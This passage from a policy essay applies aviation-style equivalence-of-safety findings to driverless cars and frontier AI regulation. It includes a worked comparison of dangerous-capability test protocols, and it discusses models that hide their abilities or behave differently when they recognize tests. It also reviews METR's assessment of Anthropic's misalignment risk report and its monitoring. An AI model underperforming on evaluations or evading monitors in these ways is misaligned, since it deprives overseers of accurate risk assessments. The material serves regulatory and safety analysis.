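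If the applicant adds a separate monitor as a compensating factor, and the monitor catches 90 percent of the network's misses, the network can miss up to one hazard in 100 and the combined system will still miss no more than one in 1,000. Showing that the network meets the one-in-100 limit takes only 299 clean trials, and 29 catches in 29 attempts are enough to show the monitor's 90 percent catch rate. Each test has up to a 5 percent chance of passing a component that falls short, so the joint confidence is at least 90 percent. To guarantee 95 percent overall, the applicant would need 368 clean trials for the network and 36 catches in 36 attempts for the monitor.

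Much of this large apparent saving depends on where the 29 misses come from, because they must be misses the network would actually make. If the network misses one hazard in 100, the applicant needs about 2,900 encounters to collect 29 misses, which brings the total above the 2,995 trials needed for the network alone. The applicant saves effort only by deliberately producing realistic misses, for example by searching in a simulator for scenes where the network misses a hazard.

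Testing a monitor on artificial misses can overstate how well it works. Suppose engineers switch the network's detections off at random, and the monitor catches nearly all of these misses. In service, the network mostly misses hazards in fog, which also blinds the monitor's camera. If the network misses one hazard in 100 and the monitor catches only half of those misses, the combined system misses one in 200. That is five times the rate the rule allows, although both components passed their tests. A reviewer should therefore ask for the monitor's catch rate on the network's own misses. The reviewer should also ask for its false alarm rate, because a monitor that sounded constantly would catch every miss but be useless.

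For the most critical functions, testing alone is impractical. The usual target for a catastrophic failure on a large airplane is no more than one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Even the service history behind the Boeing 787's flap lever, at 480 million hours, is less than a sixth of that. Hours flown with one version of a neural network would not automatically count toward a retrained version, and a network that kept learning in flight might never stay the same long enough to build up a service history of its own.

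## Applying the equivalence test to AI outside aviation

Two laws outside aviation already apply equivalence tests to AI. The EU's AI Act has one for companies that depart from official technical specifications, and US vehicle law has one that regulators have used for a car with no steering wheel.

### Common specifications under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts broad requirements on high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, and the European Commission asks European standards bodies to supply the technical detail. If they decline, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate, and no usable standard is expected, the Commission may issue its own "common specifications". Under *Article 41* of the Act, a provider that follows these specifications is presumed to comply with the Act. A provider that does not follow them must "duly justify" that its own technical solutions satisfy the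 Act "to a level at least equivalent thereto".

The justification under Article 41 sounds like an ELOS finding, but the provider departs only from a specification and must still meet the Act itself. In FAA terms, the provider is proposing a new means of compliance. Article 41 also names no official who must accept the justification before the product goes on sale, whereas the FAA must make its finding before an aircraft manufacturer gets a certificate.

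The common specifications used as a benchmark may also be temporary. Late standards are one of the grounds on which the Commission can adopt them, and a 2026 Council of the EU text amending the Act refers to delays in preparing standards for high-risk systems. But once the EU formally recognizes a standard, the Commission must repeal any common specifications that cover the same requirements. A provider that had argued equivalence to those specifications would lose its point of comparison.

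### Driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. OpenJurist's *49 USC 30113* lists four grounds on which a manufacturer that cannot comply may ask for a temporary exemption. One ground covers a new safety feature that provides at least as much safety as the standard it departs from, which is close to an ELOS finding. Another covers a vehicle whose "overall safety level" at least matches that of nonexempt vehicles, if complying with the standard would prevent the manufacturer from selling it. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest.

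The word "overall" makes the second ground looser than an ELOS finding. On its face, it would let a manufacturer offset worse visibility with better crash protection. In the flap lever case, by contrast, the factors that persuaded the FAA all concerned the same pilot error that the rule addresses.

Zoox, a robotaxi company, applied for a temporary exemption on the overall-safety ground in August 2025. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), it wanted relief from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windshield wiping, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Its car has no brake pedal because nobody will drive it by hand. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years from 31 July 2026. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes it as the first of its kind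 for a passenger vehicle without manual controls, and quotes NHTSA's finding that the car "would provide an equivalent level of safety". EVMagz reports that General Motors and Ford, which had applied earlier, withdrew their proposals after long delays.

NHTSA acknowledged how little its finding covers. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that no performance requirements exist for an automated system that replaces the driver, and that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. NHTSA could check whether the car stops as quickly as one with a pedal, but it had no standard for how reliably the software notices a pedestrian. Cathy Chase, president of a road safety group, told Axios that there is "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. Her complaint does not contradict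 NHTSA's finding, which did not cover how safely the software drives.

NHTSA instead addressed the driving software through the conditions of the exemption. Zoox must make trained remote assistants available at all times, keep its cars off the road in bad weather and report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop, and it will update the permitted operations as the technology matures. These conditions serve much of the purpose of a driving standard, but they depend on NHTSA's judgment, and the next applicant cannot tell from them how good its software has to be.

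Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks permanent manual controls, meets every applicable standard, and it asked for no exemption. NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's audit notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), raises the question of how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car. Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that the public version of its answers contains no information. A manufacturer that can certify its own product and decide which rules apply may never have to argue equivalence, and an AI law that let developers certify themselves would have the same gap.

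NHTSA is moving to rewrite the rules that Zoox could not meet. Its change to the brake standard would remove the requirement for hand- or foot-operated controls in cars that no human will ever drive, but keep the same stopping distances. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has updated the other standards. The FAA also moved from case-by-case decisions to a general rule for high-altitude airports. Standards for the driving itself will take longer. A draft House bill on commercial vehicles offers one possible baseline. According to Baker Donelson, it would require manufacturers to show that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver.

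### Proposals for frontier AI

Frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, has no established safety standard comparable to a stopping distance, but several authors have proposed regulating it on the FAA's model.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes the most detailed scheme. A developer would need the regulator's authorization before training a model above some large threshold of computing power. During training, the two would draw up a certification basis, in which the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with conditions for the model's use.

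Salvador's summary of the process has no step for a model that misses one requirement but makes up for it in another way. An equivalence finding would fit just before the regulator issues the card. It would also help with two difficulties Salvador identifies, which are writing a complete list of specific requirements and designing reliable experiments for them. A regulator that expects some of its requirements to be wrong needs a way to accept a sound model that fails a badly written requirement.

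In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for rules modeled on agencies like the FAA. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory third-party testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would give the government power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the details. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

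The framework is looser than FAA certification because developers would not need a certificate before release. Instead, an agency could seek fines or restrictions if a developer skipped a required step, or if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic offers this as one option among several. One of its suggested safeguards against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, such as an ELOS finding. OpenAI's proposal is weaker still on this point because its evaluator cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes.

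Anthropic's framework would also give developers few specific rules to depart from. They would have to test for each of the four risks but could choose the tests themselves. The specific rules are mostly administrative, such as a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, and it is hard to imagine what would compensate for a late report.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of requirement that a regulator can impose. A principle might be a duty to make AI systems safe, while a rule might be a duty to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles under close supervision and probably moving toward rules as knowledge improves.

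On that timetable, equivalence findings belong to a later stage. As with aircraft, a general duty to be safe contains no specific requirement to depart from. Once a regulator prescribes a protocol, a developer with a better or cheaper one can compare it with the prescribed one, and the regulator can use equivalence findings to keep the rule from holding back the science of testing.

### A worked example: two test protocols

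A rule might require developers to test each new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the prescribed protocol, untrained volunteers would spend several days on a planning task with the model's help, and experts would grade the results. A developer could propose replacing this test with thousands of automated questions and exercises that together take one day.

The developer should start with what the rule protects against, as in any equivalence case. Here the rule is meant to prevent the release of a dangerous model in the belief that it is harmless, so the main measure is missed dangers. False alarms also matter, as they do for an aircraft monitor.

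To measure misses, the regulator needs models whose capabilities it already knows. It could train some models to have the skill and others to lack it, then confirm the difference through long expert trials. Most of these models would be better trained on a harmless skill of similar difficulty, because a large collection of dangerous models would itself be a hazard. Some should also be trained to hide what they can do, because a real model might underperform when it recognizes a test. The staff who run the two protocols should not know how each model was trained.

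Suppose the regulator runs both protocols on 100 models that have the skill, with these invented results:

| | Prescribed protocol detects the skill | Prescribed protocol misses it |
|---|---:|---:|
| **New protocol detects the skill** | 86 | 4 |
| **New protocol misses it** | 4 | 6 |

Each protocol misses ten models, but this is weaker evidence of equivalence than it looks. The protocols disagree on eight models, so the standard error of the difference between their miss rates is about √8/100, or 2.8 percentage points. At 95 percent confidence, the new protocol could still miss nearly five percentage points more than the old one. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 2,200 models if the protocols kept disagreeing at the same rate. The models would also have to be independent, unlike a hundred variants of one original model.

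The regulator must therefore decide and state how large a difference it can tolerate. It should also compare every new proposal with the protocol in the rule. If it compared each one with the last protocol it accepted, and each was five percentage points worse, the miss rate could climb from 10 percent to 25 percent in three steps without anyone approving a large change.

The regulator then needs to look at the four models that only the new protocol missed. If they had nothing relevant in common, the developer might reasonably call the protocols equivalent. But if all four were hiding their ability, the new protocol is worse than the old one at detecting this, perhaps because a human tester rephrases a question after a suspicious answer, while an automated test goes on to the next question.

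The developer could compensate by giving a copy of the model extra training before the test to draw out hidden skills. It could also add a short session with human testers, or lower the score that triggers an alarm, though this would cause more false alarms. Each measure needs its own trial on the reference models, preferably ones the developer has not used to tune it.

Safeguards against misuse are a harder case. If a developer switches on a filter that blocks dangerous questions only after the test detects something, the filter does not compensate for a missed detection. If the developer applied the filter regardless of the test result, the regulator could accept it by reading the rule's purpose more broadly, as preventing misuse. The regulator would then be judging the filter and would need evidence that determined users cannot get around it.

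After deciding, the regulator should publish a memorandum like the FAA's. The memorandum should give the rule's purpose, the number and kinds of reference models, both error rates, the accepted margin and the compensating measures. It should withhold the test questions, because they could help a weapon-maker or let a developer train its model to pass, and state whether the decision depends on anything withheld. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) follows a similar practice. METR, an independent evaluation group, had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on material that Anthropic removed.

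### Missing baselines and unknown harms

Nobody has agreed how safe a frontier model should be. This is a serious problem for an overall verdict on a model, and NHTSA ran into a version of it with Zoox's driving software. An equivalence finding does not require such agreement. In the protocol example, the regulator only has to know how well the prescribed test performs. However, the finding carries over any weakness in the rule. If the prescribed protocol misses a third of dangerous models, an equivalent one may do so too, and fixing that requires a better rule.

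Unlike a flap lever, a general-purpose AI model also has no fixed list of uses. The same model might write software and give medical advice. A regulator can respond by confining each finding to one hazard, as Amodei's proposal confines the blocking power to four hazards. Other hazards would then go unchecked, so the regulator would need something like the FAA's separate check for unsafe features. Limits on use helped Zoox, but an AI developer can enforce them only if it keeps control of its model, which it gives up by publishing the weights.

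*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly in several respects, one of which is that people may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone attach probabilities to them. Comparing two protocols avoids some of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to predict how much harm a capability will cause. But the comparison covers only the capabilities that someone thought to include. Human testers may notice something alarming that is not on their score sheet, much as a pilot looking through a windshield may notice smoke. An automated replacement could match them on every listed item without providing that protection. A cautious regulator would keep some open-ended human testing even after accepting the new protocol.

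### Models that keep changing

Developers may update a model many times in the time the FAA takes to certify one aircraft. If each version needed its own finding, the regulator would fall behind. This is less of a problem in the protocol example, because the finding concerns the test and the developer can run an accepted test on every new version. NHTSA instead requires Zoox to disclose major software and hardware releases, and revises its permission over time.

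A finding that a test is equivalent can become invalid as models change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Either problem could make a protocol fail on new models even if it worked on every earlier one. The regulator should therefore set an expiry date for the finding and name the events that would trigger a new comparison, such as evidence that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Aircraft findings need this less because pilots' hands and eyes stay much the same.

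### Reviewers who know less than the developer

A developer knows its model far better than any regulator does, and it chooses which evidence to present. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what an outside reviewer can achieve despite these limits.

The August report argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, is low. Its supporting claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October.

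Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The outcome of an equivalence case would depend on whether a model is safe because of its safeguards or because it is too weak to do harm. Suppose a developer departed from a rule and offered its monitoring as the compensating factor. A reviewer who thought the model harmless only because it was weak would have to reject the argument, even while agreeing that the model was safe for now. A finding based on the model's weakness would also lose its support when a more capable model replaced it.

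METR did this with limited access, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. In its framework, Anthropic proposes that public readers should be able to reach a similar overall conclusion about risk as someone with full access. The August report may have met that test on the level of risk, but it gave the public too favorable a picture of the monitoring.

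For its November review of the section on automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. An outsider can evidently find weaknesses in a developer's argument without being able to build the model.

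Outsiders have a much harder time discovering evidence that the developer never collected. A regulator judging equivalence should therefore run at least part of the comparison itself, using some reference models that the developer has never seen.
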